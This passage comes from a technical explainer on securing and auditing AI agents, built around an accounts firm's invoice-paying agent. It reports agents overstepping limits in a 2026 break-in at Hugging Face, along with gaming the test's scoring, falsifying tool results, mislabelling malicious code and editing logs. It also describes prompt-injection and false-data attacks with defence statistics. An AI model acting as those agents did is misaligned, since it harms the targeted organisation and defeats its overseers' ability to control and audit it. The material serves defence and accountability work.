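Narrowing the token, or attenuation, accounts for the first two rows. It prevents the edit, protects the other suppliers and can reduce the possible loss from €5,000 to €480. But a token that lets the agent pay this invoice also lets it get wrong any detail of the payment that the token doesn't specify. The account number is one such detail that can be added, but somebody has to think of each one in advance. If supplier 7 billed €480 for goods it never delivered and used its usual account, no token could reveal the fraud. The firm would have to compare the invoice with its orders and deliveries, as it would if a human clerk made the payment.

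### How data tracking works

Security engineers call the tracking of data information-flow control, and they used it in ordinary software long before agents. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, explain the version for agents. Each piece of data has a label, and anything that the model produces takes the most restrictive label among its inputs:

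```
trusted   + trusted   = trusted
trusted   + untrusted = untrusted
```

A second label lists who may read the data, and combined documents follow the intersection rule from Ana and Ben's shared conversation.

Rules for the tools then use these labels to decide which calls can run. A tool with serious effects runs only if trusted data led to the call and the arguments that matter are also trusted. A tool that sends data out can also run if every recipient is allowed to read the data.

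Once an agent reads an invoice, its whole context becomes untrusted. A common solution uses two models. The program stores the invoice in a variable, and the planning model receives only the variable's name. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and extracts the amount into another variable. The planning model can pass that variable to the payment system without receiving its contents, so instructions planted in the invoice cannot change the plan.

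The extracted amount is still untrusted, though, like every other figure on the invoice. A rule that payments may use only trusted values would therefore block every payment whose amount came from the invoice. The accounts firm needs a separate rule for each argument. It could accept the amount from the invoice if it matches an order, but take the account number only from the supplier's record.

### What the defences cost

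Choi and colleagues tested seven defences on a version of AgentDojo, the benchmark that Muruaga also used. Their agent used GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had trained to distinguish instructions from data. With no further defence, only 0.2% of 935 planted instructions worked.

That result is not reassuring, because attackers don't have to use instructions. Choi and colleagues also tested 108 attacks that plant false data formatted to look like a record from a trusted source. An invoice might, for example, contain what looks like an entry from the firm's own supplier directory. When an attack works, the agent continues with Ana's task but uses the attacker's false data. These attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time.

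| Defence | False-data attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own training | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Unpredictable codes in field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which checks calls and their arguments | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL with strict data tracking | 0% | 36.5% |

Defences that look for suspicious text did worst. A classifier that screens incoming data caught none of the 108 attacks. A second model that judged whether the agent's actions fitted the user's request let 45.4% of them succeed, which makes sense because the actions did fit the request. This model referred 14 attacks to a person but gave the right reason for only one.

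Without CaMeL's data rules, 25.0% of the attacks worked, because the false data misled the model that extracts values. With ordinary tracking, 23.1% worked, which Choi and colleagues attribute to a bug that dropped labels during extraction. Strict tracking also covers indirect influence, such as a decision that depends on untrusted data. It stopped every attack, but it also blocked more than half of the tasks that the undefended agent could complete. If Ana's ten daily tasks resembled the benchmark's, she would get three or four done instead of eight or nine.

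The test is a rough guide for an accounts firm, since only 9 of the 108 attacks were in the banking tasks. The 0.2% is probably too optimistic, because the attacks were a fixed set. Kolluri and colleagues cite work in which Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to the defence and got past a combination of two training methods every time. *AutoDojo* (2026) automates this kind of test by having a language model study which attacks came closest to working and write new ones.

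Other reports of perfect protection are hard to compare. Rashidi describes the Open Agent Passport, in which a strict policy check before each tool call cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0%. A policy can also reach 0% by refusing nearly everything, so that figure means little without the number of legitimate tasks that still worked. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports both attacks blocked and legitimate tasks completed. Its rules blocked every attempt to email out secret data and let every harmless email through, but it ran only five trials of each configuration.

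Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons such as Choi's make data tracking look worse than it is, because the undefended agent completes more tasks partly by never having to ask permission. A firm that didn't trust its agent would require approval for every action with serious effects. On AgentDojo, using OpenAI's older o3-mini model, an agent under that rule completed only 24.3% of tasks without asking anyone, compared with 50.1% for Fides, a system with data tracking. Prudentia, their own design, completed 59.1% because it gives the planning model information about the labels and rules, so the model can avoid steps that would need approval.

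This is a fair point for the accounts firm, where the alternative to data tracking is a stream of prompts that Ana would stop reading. But the calculation assumes that people approve every legitimate action and reject every attack. Prudentia also did best on tasks that, unlike paying an invoice, don't depend on untrusted content. In a second benchmark, it needed no approvals and no attack succeeded, but the tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post.

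For tasks like that, Prudentia can ask the user to endorse a document and then treat its contents as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email containing ten jobs, where one endorsement replaces ten approvals. This seems unwise for invoices, because Ana would be vouching for the whole file, including any text she overlooked or her screen didn't show. It would be safer to let her endorse a single value, such as an account number she has confirmed by phone.

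Labels also spread when several instances work together. If subagent 118 reads an untrusted invoice and reports to 117, both become untrusted, and so does any subagent that 117 instructs afterwards. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this spread in systems of different structures and sizes. The number of agents and the way tools were divided among them strongly affected how far labels spread and how much useful work the system lost.

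For the accounts agent, the division of tools matters most between reading an invoice and paying it. Surapani and colleagues suggest that an agent that has read untrusted content should lose its permission to make changes until something outside the model authorises it again. The firm could have 118 read the invoice and return only an invoice number and an amount, in a fixed format that allows no free text. The payment system would check both against the order and look up the account itself. A false amount could still reach that check, but the format would have no field for a request to change banks.

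## Tracing an action to an instance and a person

Suppose the payment system still accepts account numbers from the agent, and supplier 7's €480 goes to the fraudster. Two weeks later the supplier asks where its money is, and the firm's auditor wants to know who made the payment.

The auditor may want to know whose authority the agent used, which deployment it belonged to, which of the 240 instances sent the request, what that instance had read, or who is accountable for the loss. Ana's name largely answers all of these questions when she makes a payment herself, but each may have a different answer when the agent makes it, and the usual records cover only some of them.

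### One payment in three records

The payment system's ordinary log might contain this line:

```
2026-12-01T09:03:12Z  ana@firm.example  schedule-payment  S-07  EUR 480.00  accepted
```

If the agent used impersonation, the log line would be the same as if Ana had made the payment herself. If it used a shared service account, the line would contain "accounts-agent" instead of her name.

The delegation token that instance 117 presented contains both Ana's name and the instance's. But the payment system has to save those claims when it accepts the request, because the token expires at 09:05 and there may be no copy left two weeks later. The token also shows only what 117 was allowed to do, so to find out what it did, the auditor needs the log and an identifier that links it to the token.

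A full session record goes further. The program that carries out 117's tool calls could write one like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-01T09:03:12Z",
  "action": "schedule payment",
  "request": {"supplier": "S-07", "invoice": "2026-1184",
              "amount": "480.00", "currency": "EUR",
              "account": "ending 4410"},
  "subject": "ana@firm.example",
  "actor": "spiffe://firm.example/accounts-agent/instance-117",
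  "token_id": "tok-58213",
  "configuration": "accounts-agent, version 31",
  "model": "sha256:9f2c...",
  "context": [
    {"from": "ana@firm.example", "text": "sha256:41aa..."},
    {"from": "instance-118", "text": "sha256:c07d...",
     "source": "invoice 2026-1184"}
  ],
  "previous_record": "sha256:b71e...",
  "signature": "..."
}
```

The "context" field shows that instance 117 had received Ana's request and a report from subagent 118 before it paid. Instance 117 never opened the invoice. The auditor can go from this record to 118's, and then to the invoice with the extra line about a new bank account.

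The record contains hashes of these texts instead of the texts, so that access to the log doesn't give access to the invoices from Ana's suppliers. The firm would keep the texts in a separate store with its own permissions. The auditor can recompute the hashes to check that nobody has changed the stored copies.

| Question | Log line | Delegation token | Full session record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose authority? | Ana, unless the agent used a shared account | Ana | Ana |
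| Which deployment? | Only if the agent has its own account | The accounts agent | The accounts agent, with its configuration and model |
| Which instance? | Unknown | 117, if instances have separate identities | 117, which relied on 118 |
| What had it read? | Unknown | Unknown | Ana's request and 118's report |
| Who answers for the loss? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### What a signature proves

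Auditors want records that nobody can credibly disown later, a property called non-repudiation. A signature provides this if only one party has the private key. A macaroon doesn't, because the service that checks it could also have made it. A DPoP proof is signed with the client's private key, but the signature doesn't cover the body of the request, so it can't prove whether the agent asked to pay €480 or €4,800.

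Even a signature over the whole payment request proves only that something with access to 117's key signed it, which could be a forked copy. It doesn't show what Ana wanted. She can truthfully deny having asked for a new account number, and the firm would need a separate record of her approving that number to contradict her.

The program around the model signs whatever payment the model proposes, so the signature is equally valid whether Ana asked for the payment, planted text caused it, or the model misread a digit. A signed record therefore identifies the credential used for an action but not the reason for the action.

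### Why the model paid

The full record shows that 117 had read 118's report before paying, so the report may have prompted the payment. To test this, the firm could run the same model on the same context 50 times with the new bank details and 50 times without them. If the model paid the new account in 45 of the first 50 runs and none of the others, the bank details would be the likely cause. A single replay wouldn't be enough because the model's output can vary. The firm would also need the exact model, settings and text, and the model provider may have retired the version involved.

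117's own explanation of why it paid is weak evidence, although asking for it would be quicker. A model generates an explanation from its context, as it does any other text, and has no log of its internal calculations to consult. It may give a reason that fits the facts but played no part in the decision. The planted text is also still in the context. If the invoice included a claim that somebody had confirmed the new account by phone, 117 might repeat it to the auditor with no sign of doubt.

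If 117 has already shut down, the firm can only give 117's transcript to a new instance, which is in much the same position as a human reader but reads faster.

Reasoning that the model wrote before it paid is somewhat better, since nobody had yet asked it to justify anything. The reasoning can still leave out what mattered, or present a harmful step as safe, as the coding agents in Choi and colleagues' test did. The auditor can use either kind of explanation as a lead. If 117 mentions a change of bank, the auditor can check the invoice for one.

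### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company used more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct a timeline and list the credentials the attacker had touched. The company could tell that the attacker was an autonomous agent system, but not which model it used. Four days later, the company still hadn't publicly attributed the attack, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

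Hugging Face couldn't learn much more than that from its own records. The agents had found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet, so a log of account names would have identified people who had nothing to do with the attack. OpenAI had better records, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company didn't know its agents were hacking Hugging Face.

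METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later examined OpenAI's records with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. One or two agents were previously thought to be responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The accounts firm would call each of these agents an instance.

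The investigators could identify the models fairly confidently. They attribute about 95% of the agents to an internal research model and 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, though they can't rule out a small contribution from other models. Telling the instances apart took much more work and relied on two records.

| Record | Contents | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the message board | About 1.2 million entries, which formed over 70,000 messages and files | Some agents also communicated elsewhere, and agents might have altered entries before OpenAI made the copy |
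| Transcripts | The actions and written reasoning of about 1,300 agents | Missing passages, no times for individual actions, and some false tool results |

Agents on the board chose their own names, and nothing prevented one from using another's. METR was unsure at first whether each name belonged to a single agent. It also mistook "PHASEONE", which was part of the names of two agents with the same task, for a project stage. The investigators did not conclude that a name usually referred to one agent until they had matched messages to transcripts.

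On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an action. Several agents then started signing important messages. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had published public keys, and 429 of the board's roughly 63,000 non-file messages were signed. Signatures could show that two messages came from the same key, but no outside party had checked which instance held it. SPIRE's attestation provides that check. At least one agent also seems to have acted on a signed message without verifying the signature.

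To measure how well messages could be traced, the investigators had AI agents search the transcripts for the action that produced each of 100 randomly chosen messages. They found the exact action for 93, found only the likely author for six, and couldn't trace one. With a sample this size, the true share of messages traceable to an exact action could be between about 86% and 97%.

An earlier attempt went much worse. When the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, OpenAI repeated their test and could trace 25% of roughly 300 messages about the attack. The method improved between the two tests, but the main change was that OpenAI supplied transcripts for nearly all the agents involved. This is a reason for the accounts firm to keep session records for all 240 instances, since a missing record could belong to the instance that took the action being traced.

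The order of events was less certain because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. METR estimated the other times from moments when an agent saw a clock. For estimates with known times before and after them, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. Even an error of a few minutes can make it look as if an idea passed between two agents in the opposite direction.

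Agents deliberately falsified tool results in at least 96 transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out subtler cases. A transcript was therefore good evidence of which agent had acted, but slightly weaker evidence of what it had done.

The reasons for the attack are even less certain. An AI model sorted the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as seeking information about how OpenAI's test was scored or access to the scoring system, and 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour (an agent could have several motives). The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully. They also couldn't rerun the main model with different inputs, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access.

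The agents' descriptions of what had happened were unreliable, sometimes by mistake and sometimes on purpose. One agent lost part of its history when its container was reset, then came across its own messages and didn't remember sending them. The agent that started the board concluded that many others had discovered messaging at the same time, when they were actually copying it. An investigator who asked either agent would have got a sincere-sounding wrong answer. Other agents deliberately wrote false descriptions, such as labelling malicious code "isolated diagnostics".

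The transcripts were too long to read, often millions of tokens each, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part. They estimate that this used about $400,000 of API credits. Sol's summary of the "diagnostics" episode didn't make clear that the agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the first had been too harsh, partly because other agents on the board had approved the code. The investigators didn't catch Sol lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

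Readers who commented on a copy of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, reasonably objected to this use of Sol, the narrow range of dates and questions, and OpenAI's right to redact the text. However, METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the text says so, and OpenAI invited the investigators back twice to examine more data. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also brought in outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. The figure of 700 agents seems more reliable than any account of their motives, though it too comes from Sol's reading of the transcripts.

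A delegation chain would have shown little about how the agents organised themselves. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. But no person had authorised it to assign anything, and it passed on instructions rather than permissions, so its influence shows only in the messages and transcripts.

### Records that agents can't rewrite

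Many of the agents tried to change the evidence. In the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) explains that the agents edited some logs they could reach, but the transcripts came from a different source. The investigators found no successful edit of that source in the period they studied.

*The agents used better integrity primitives*, a critical post about the investigation, argues that such transcripts are only logs, which show what probably happened, whereas an audit trail must let an outsider verify it. The post recommends having the program that executes tool calls sign each record, outside the agent's reach and with a key the agent doesn't hold. Each record should also include a timestamp and a hash of the previous record.

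The "previous_record" field in Ana's example is such a hash. If somebody deleted the record of the €480 payment, the next record would refer to one that no longer existed. If somebody changed the amount, the hash would no longer match. A thief with the signing key could rebuild the whole chain, so the post also recommends that records be forward-secure. The program regularly replaces its key and destroys the old one, so that somebody who steals today's key can't use it to forge yesterday's records.

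These measures can't reveal an action that never entered the chain. To find one, the firm has to compare the agent's records with another system's. If a payment appears in the payment system but not in 117's session record, something bypassed the recorder. The accounts firm can make this comparison with fairly little extra work because the invoice and payment systems already keep logs.

Signed and chained records are older than AI agents and work for them without much change, but the firm has to record more. The request and the program's version are usually enough to explain a fixed program's result, but for an agent the firm also needs a record of everything the model read.

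### Finding the step that caused a failure

Even with a complete and accurate record, an auditor must still find the mistake that caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for this task. It contains logs of failed tasks from 127 systems of cooperating agents. For each failure, people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed.

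The researchers then asked language models to find both the agent and the step at fault. They tried giving the model the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time, and repeatedly asking which half of the log contained the mistake. The best method for finding the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best for finding the exact step was right in 14.2%. An administrator at the accounts firm who relied on the best method to choose which instance to suspend would choose the wrong one nearly half the time.

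Later work improved on this. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (West, Weng and colleagues, 2025) had the model look for hidden causes, propose a correction and predict whether the task would then have succeeded. It found the right step in 47.5% of the failures from automatically generated systems and 29.3% of those from hand-built ones. *AgenTracer* (2025) trained a small model on failures whose cause was known, because the researchers had either inserted the error or replayed the task with a step corrected. On Who&When, this model beat much larger general models by up to 18 percentage points.

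The models in those tests are now more than a year old, so the percentages probably understate what today's models can do. METR's tracing test is more recent and its results are far better, but the task was easier. A message has one author, and a search can find matching text, whereas identifying the cause of a failure requires working out what would have happened otherwise.

The €480 payment is a case where naming one culprit may not be the most useful answer. Subagent 118 passed on a false account number, subagent 117 used it, and the payment system accepted it. In a benchmark that asks for the earliest decisive mistake, the answer would be 118's. The firm would do better to fix the payment system, because that would also block payment on the next planted invoice, whichever instance read it.

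### Identifying an agent to outsiders

Suppose Ana's agent visits supplier 7's website to download a missing invoice and sends 10,000 requests by mistake. The supplier needs to know whom to contact but can't see the firm's session records. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance an identifier that the other party can look up. The identifier could lead to information such as the system's safety certifications, past incidents and a contact who can shut it down. The paper compares this to aircraft identification, which lets an investigator identify both a particular plane and others of the same model.

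Web Bot Auth, which an IETF working group is developing, has the narrower purpose of letting a website verify which operator an agent belongs to. The operator publishes its public keys at a fixed address on its own website. Its agent signs each web request, and the signature covers the name of the site receiving the request and the period for which the signature is valid. The receiving site fetches the operator's public key and checks the signature. Sites have traditionally recognised automated visitors by a label in the request, which anyone can copy, or by network address, which unrelated customers of one cloud provider may share.

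Supplier 7 could learn from the accounts firm's signature which company to call, but not that instance 117 was working for Ana. The firm could work that out from its own records, using the time and details of the request.

Neither scheme would have identified the agents that attacked Hugging Face unless something outside the agents' control had signed their traffic. An agent can leave out its identifier, and a hacked machine belonging to somebody else can send requests without one. Identifiers help a site recognise agents whose operators cooperate. The site can then be stricter with other agents, which gives their operators a reason to sign too.

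The privacy objection also rests on that pressure. People can read most websites without giving a name, and they might lose this freedom if they had to use an identified agent. Identifiers that change with each task reduce tracking, but they don't help somebody who runs an open model at home, because that person is both the operator and the user. Sites might also accept only signatures from a few large companies, which would shut out even well-behaved small operators.

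One reply is to require identification only where the stakes justify it. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most warranted when a system could have a large effect, for example by making financial transactions or contacting people. Ana's agent would then need an ID to pay supplier 7 but not to read its price list. Ana would lose little privacy, because a payment already reveals the payer to the bank and the supplier.

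Another reply is to use an anonymous cryptographic credential, which can prove that a trusted organisation has approved an agent, and limit how many requests it makes, without revealing which agent it is. This protects somebody who only wants to read, but the site can't trace the agent if something later goes wrong. As a compromise, the operator can keep the link between a changing identifier and a person, and disclose it only when the law requires. The user then has to trust the operator, much as Ana already trusts her employer with her login records.

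### Who answers for the agent

An agent can't own money, sign a contract in its own right or appear in court. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents. The EU's AI Act, for instance, classifies systems by risk but doesn't assign responsibility when a delegated agent exceeds its mandate.

The victim still has someone to sue, because ordinary contract and negligence law applies to the people and companies involved. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812 to a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Although this was a small claim about a simple chatbot, the tribunal's reasoning extends easily to an agent that a firm chooses to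 run.

The accounts firm would therefore normally still owe supplier 7 its €480, whichever instance made the mistake. It might recover some of the money from the company that supplied the agent, depending on their contract. Any blame Ana bears inside the firm should depend on what she could control. If she approved a screen that clearly showed the new account number, she should have to explain why. If the agent paid without asking her, the token in her name shows only that the firm let the agent use her authority.

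The firm can name an owner for the deployment in advance, as Microsoft's directory allows with its sponsor field, and write down what that person is responsible for. Otherwise, an investigation may correctly trace the payment to instance 117, a process that ended two weeks ago, without finding a person responsible for it.

The Hugging Face investigation left the same question open. OpenAI was the operator because it started the tests and ran the machines, even though it didn't know what its agents were doing. But the investigation's agreed scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, and METR didn't examine which staff decisions had made the attack possible. The investigators could trace most messages to a specific agent among more than a thousand, but no agent could be held to account.

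## Withdrawing access from copies and orphaned subagents

If the firm had noticed the €480 payment at 09:04, less than a minute after instance 117 made it, and had stopped 117 at once, it would have ended only that process. Subagent 118 could still have been reading invoices, 117's token would have worked until 09:05 for anyone who had copied it, and the payment would still have been waiting in the payment system.

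Closing an employee's account is simpler, because Ana's work stops when she does. It isn't instant even for her, though. API Evangelist, a website about software interfaces, gives the example of someone who is fired 40 minutes after receiving a one-hour token. OAuth has no way to tell the services that accept the token, so it works for another 20 minutes. An agent has the same problem, and it also leaves other things behind:

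| What remains | Example | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| The task | The platform restarts the job in a new instance | Cancelling the job as well as the instance |
| Pending actions | A payment scheduled for Friday | Cancelling it in the payment system |
| Tokens | 117's access and refresh tokens | Expiry or revocation |
| Subagents | Instances 118 to 122 | Stopping each one and withdrawing its tokens |
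| Stored results | A note containing the fraudster's account number | Deleting it |

Zhou and Zhang warn that a retry can repeat an action whose outcome is unknown. If the firm stops 117 after it sends a payment but before it receives confirmation, a replacement instance may pay again. The payment system can prevent this by accepting only one payment per invoice.

An administrator can also wrongly believe that access has ended. Wes (2026), in *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency*, describes a test by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, in which staff playing the attackers turned a stolen refresh token into a new application credential. The new credential survived the response, which had focused on the user. Wes recommends comparing the time of the revocation with the time of the last successful request, because the revocation command can report success while access continues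 elsewhere.

### Waiting for tokens to expire

Letting tokens expire is the simplest way to withdraw access because nobody has to send a message. On 15 September, NIST (2026) published its final guidance on protecting tokens. *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that access tokens should last no more than an hour and that services must reject expired ones. The guidance is voluntary and applies to signed tokens that agents use, but NIST and CISA are still working on guidelines for the wider risks of agents' access.

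The accounts firm uses much shorter, five-minute tokens, but delegation can extend access beyond five minutes. Suppose instance 117 gets a token at 09:00 and, just before it expires, exchanges it for a token for instance 118. Instance 118 then does the same for its subagent, instance 123.

| Token holder | Expiry if each token gets a fresh lifetime | Expiry if a child's token may not outlive its parent's |
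|---|---|---|
| 117 | 09:05 | 09:05 |
| 118 | 09:10 | 09:05 |
| 123 | 09:15 | 09:05 |

A chain of three can therefore keep access for up to 15 minutes with fresh lifetimes, but only 5 minutes with the cap. With one-hour tokens, the figures would be three hours and one hour. If the server doesn't limit the chain's length, fresh lifetimes allow access to continue indefinitely.

The cap doesn't help if 117 has a refresh token, because 117 can renew its access and then delegate again. The administrator has to revoke the refresh token too, and the authorization server should check before every exchange that Ana's grant still stands. Access then ends within five minutes of the withdrawal. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), the December draft of NIST's guidance, says the advantage of refresh tokens is that a provider can stop issuing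 access tokens without having to make each one revocable.

Short token lifetimes add fairly little load to the server. If each of the 240 instances holds one five-minute token, the server handles 48 renewals a minute at peak, compared with 4 for one-hour tokens. However, if the server fails, every instance loses access within five minutes. AARC's *Recommendations for token lifetimes*, written for scientific computing services, reports that users, operators and security experts disagree about the best lifetime. It bases its advice on the harm an attacker could do with a stolen token. By that standard, a token for payments should expire sooner than one for reading invoices. Galluzzo and Regenscheid suggest that providers consider single-use tokens for high-risk applications.

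### Checking a list or sending a signal

For payments, even five minutes may be too long. The payment system could check every token with the authorization server before accepting a request, so a revocation would take effect at the next request. If each of the 240 instances made 10 requests a minute, and every service checked every request, the server would handle 40 checks a second. The services could instead download a list of revoked tokens every 30 seconds, but then a revoked token might work for another 30 seconds. The list stays short because the server can remove each token once it expires.

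The firm also has to decide what happens when a service can't reach the server. If the service refuses all requests, an outage stops legitimate work. If it accepts them, an attacker who can block the connection can keep using a revoked token.

Many services check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the server that issued it. This is fast, but the NIST draft says that such systems can't always revoke access everywhere immediately, and that revoking every token derived from one user's sign-in may be technically impossible. IDPro considers real-time revocation ideal and advises organisations without it to choose token lifetimes carefully.

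The list needs an entry for every affected token. Listing only 117's token wouldn't stop 118, because services are not allowed to base access decisions on the earlier actors in a token. The authorization server therefore has to record which token came from which, and list 118's token separately.

*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a standard request that tells an authorization server to revoke all of a user's tokens and require a new sign-in. This is suitable when Ana leaves, but it is too broad for stopping one faulty instance because it would interrupt everything else the agent was doing for her. The proposal is an individual draft, and its February version was due to expire in August.

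Under the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, one system sends another a signed message when something relevant happens, instead of waiting for a query. The Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol (CAEP) defines messages for events such as a revoked session, a changed credential or a device that no longer meets security rules. A companion profile, RISC, covers compromised accounts. All three became final specifications in September 2025, according to API Evangelist.

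Signals are most useful to the accounts firm when an outside company runs the payment system. The firm can tell the company to end 117's session without having to answer a query about every payment. The delay is the time the message takes to arrive plus the time the company takes to act on it. Each receiver has to build software to handle the signals. The firm and the receiver also have to agree on an identifier for an instance, because the events that API Evangelist lists concern sessions, credentials, devices and accounts rather than instances.

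A service that receives no signal can't tell whether one was lost or none was sent. The firm can ask for acknowledgements and send regular test signals. It should also keep the five-minute expiry, which limits the harm from a lost signal.

| Method | Delay | Main cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute expiry with a cap | Up to 5 minutes | Frequent renewals | A request succeeds after the expiry time |
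| Asking the server at each call | Until the next request | A lookup for every request | A request succeeds after the revocation |
| Downloaded list | Up to the time between downloads | Distributing the list | The service's copy is out of date |
| Pushed signal | Delivery and processing time | A receiver at every service | No acknowledgement, or activity after the signal |
| Cancelling a delegation tree | That of the method used to deliver it | A record of every delegation | A descendant keeps working, or an unrelated task stops |

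These methods won't stop a thief who has the authorization server's signing key and can make new tokens. Mascellino describes an attack in which foreign actors used a mistakenly exposed signing key to forge tokens and take more than 60,000 emails from one US agency. A forged token won't be on a list of revoked tokens, and the thief can choose its expiry time. The firm would have to replace the key and make every service stop accepting the old one, which would cancel the tokens of all 240 instances. Wes warns that some applications may store a local copy of an old key and keep trusting it.

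NIST's final guidance recommends replacing signing keys at least every 90 days for high-impact systems and within a year for others. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* that cloud providers must protect the keys and offer security options, while customers must configure those options. If the accounts firm rents its authorization server, it should check the token lifetime itself.

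### Orphaned subagents

A subagent becomes an orphan when it keeps running after its parent ends. The parent may have crashed, been stopped by an administrator, or finished without waiting for a slow subagent. Subagent 118 could go on reading invoices for a report that no instance will collect. Its token is still valid, so the invoice system would still accept its requests.

The platform can prevent most orphans by stopping an instance's subagents whenever the instance ends. If they run on different machines, the platform may not learn of a crash right away. In that case, it could require 117 to confirm every 30 seconds that it is still running, and stop renewing 118's token after two missed confirmations. With five-minute tokens, 118 might keep its access for about six minutes after 117 crashed. But a brief network fault could end a healthy task.

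When an orphan such as 118 has nearly finished useful work, a replacement for 117 could take it over, but the replacement should give 118 a new grant so that the log shows which instance 118 now works for. An administrator can find orphans that the platform has missed by looking for tokens that are still in use after their parent instance has ended.

Expiry, lists and signals all carry over to agents, but the firm has to apply them to whole families of instances. It can do this directly by cancelling a delegation tree. The authorization server finds the tokens derived from 117's and revokes them together, as the broker in *Delegation Without Trust* does. This works well if each subagent has only one parent.

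### A subagent with two parents

Suppose Ben's main instance, 131, also asks 118 to check supplier 7's invoices, which both he and Ana may read. Agent 118 has its own subagent, 123. The firm then withdraws 117's delegation to 118. If the firm cancels everything below that delegation, Ben's work stops too, even though nobody withdrew his permission.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule for this case: an agent keeps its authority as long as at least one valid path connects it to a trusted source. If G is the graph of all delegations and e is the one to withdraw, the agents that should lose authority are:

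```
T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)
```

Here "reach" means every agent that a chain of valid delegations connects to a trusted source, and the backslash means "except". The software finds the agents that had authority before the withdrawal but not afterwards.

```
Before:                       117, 131, 118, 123
Without 117 → 118:            117, 131, 118, 123
Agents that lose authority:   none
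```

If Ben hadn't delegated to 118, only 117 and 131 would remain in the second line, so 118 and 123 would lose their authority.

When several delegations are withdrawn at once, a program can miss agents if it checks each withdrawal separately against the original graph and combines the results. Removing only 117's or only 131's delegation leaves 118 with a valid path through the other. The program would therefore revoke nothing when both are withdrawn, although 118 no longer has a valid path. In random graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of the 39,991 combinations that Liu and colleagues sampled. The program can avoid the mistake by removing all the withdrawn delegations before it looks for paths.

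A chain that crosses into another organisation causes the opposite problem. If 123 ran at the payment company, the firm could revoke 118 but might have no way to revoke 123. VERA has organisations sign each delegation and revocation, so the payment company can work out for itself that 123 has lost its authority.

Liu and colleagues tested the rule on 25 combinations of workflow and input built with LangGraph, running each one 20 times. Agents had more than one parent in 13 of the 25. Over 1,960 withdrawals, cancelling the whole tree revoked exactly the right agents in 35.7% of cases, and cancelling only within one organisation did so in 49.0%. VERA did so in every case, as expected, because its rule defines which agents are the right ones. Liu and colleagues designed these workflows themselves, so the percentages don't show how common the problem is in practice. A set of 28 LangGraph applications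 by other developers gives better evidence of that. Of the 47 graphs extracted from their code, 31 had at least one component with several parents.

The computation itself takes little time. For 200 agents, about as many as the accounts firm runs, finding the affected ones took 0.17 milliseconds and checking the signed evidence took 46 milliseconds. A service does this once for each revocation, not for every request.

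VERA doesn't address how quickly a revocation arrives. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating how many requests could still succeed by multiplying the request rate by the sum of the token lifetime and the delivery delay. If 118 made 6 requests a minute and the revocation took 30 seconds to arrive, 33 more requests could succeed with five-minute tokens, and 363 with one-hour tokens.

The firm would have to apply the rule separately to each permission. If Ana's grant also let 118 read supplier 3's invoices and Ben's didn't, 118 should keep its access to supplier 7 and lose its access to supplier 3. Its context may still contain supplier 3's invoices, though, so it would be safer to start a new instance for Ben. The rule also assumes that either parent's authority is enough. If an action needs both Ana's and Ben's approval, losing one should stop it.

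The reason for withdrawing access also matters. If 117 simply finished its task, Ben's work should continue. If the firm stopped 117 because it had followed planted instructions, 117 may have passed them to 118, and Ben's valid delegation doesn't make 118 safe. Liu and colleagues accept that broader revocation suits cases such as a stolen key. If planted instructions were the reason, the accounts firm should use its session records to find and stop every instance that read 117's output.

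### An instance, a deployment or a model version

| Access withdrawn from | Typical reason | What the administrator changes | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
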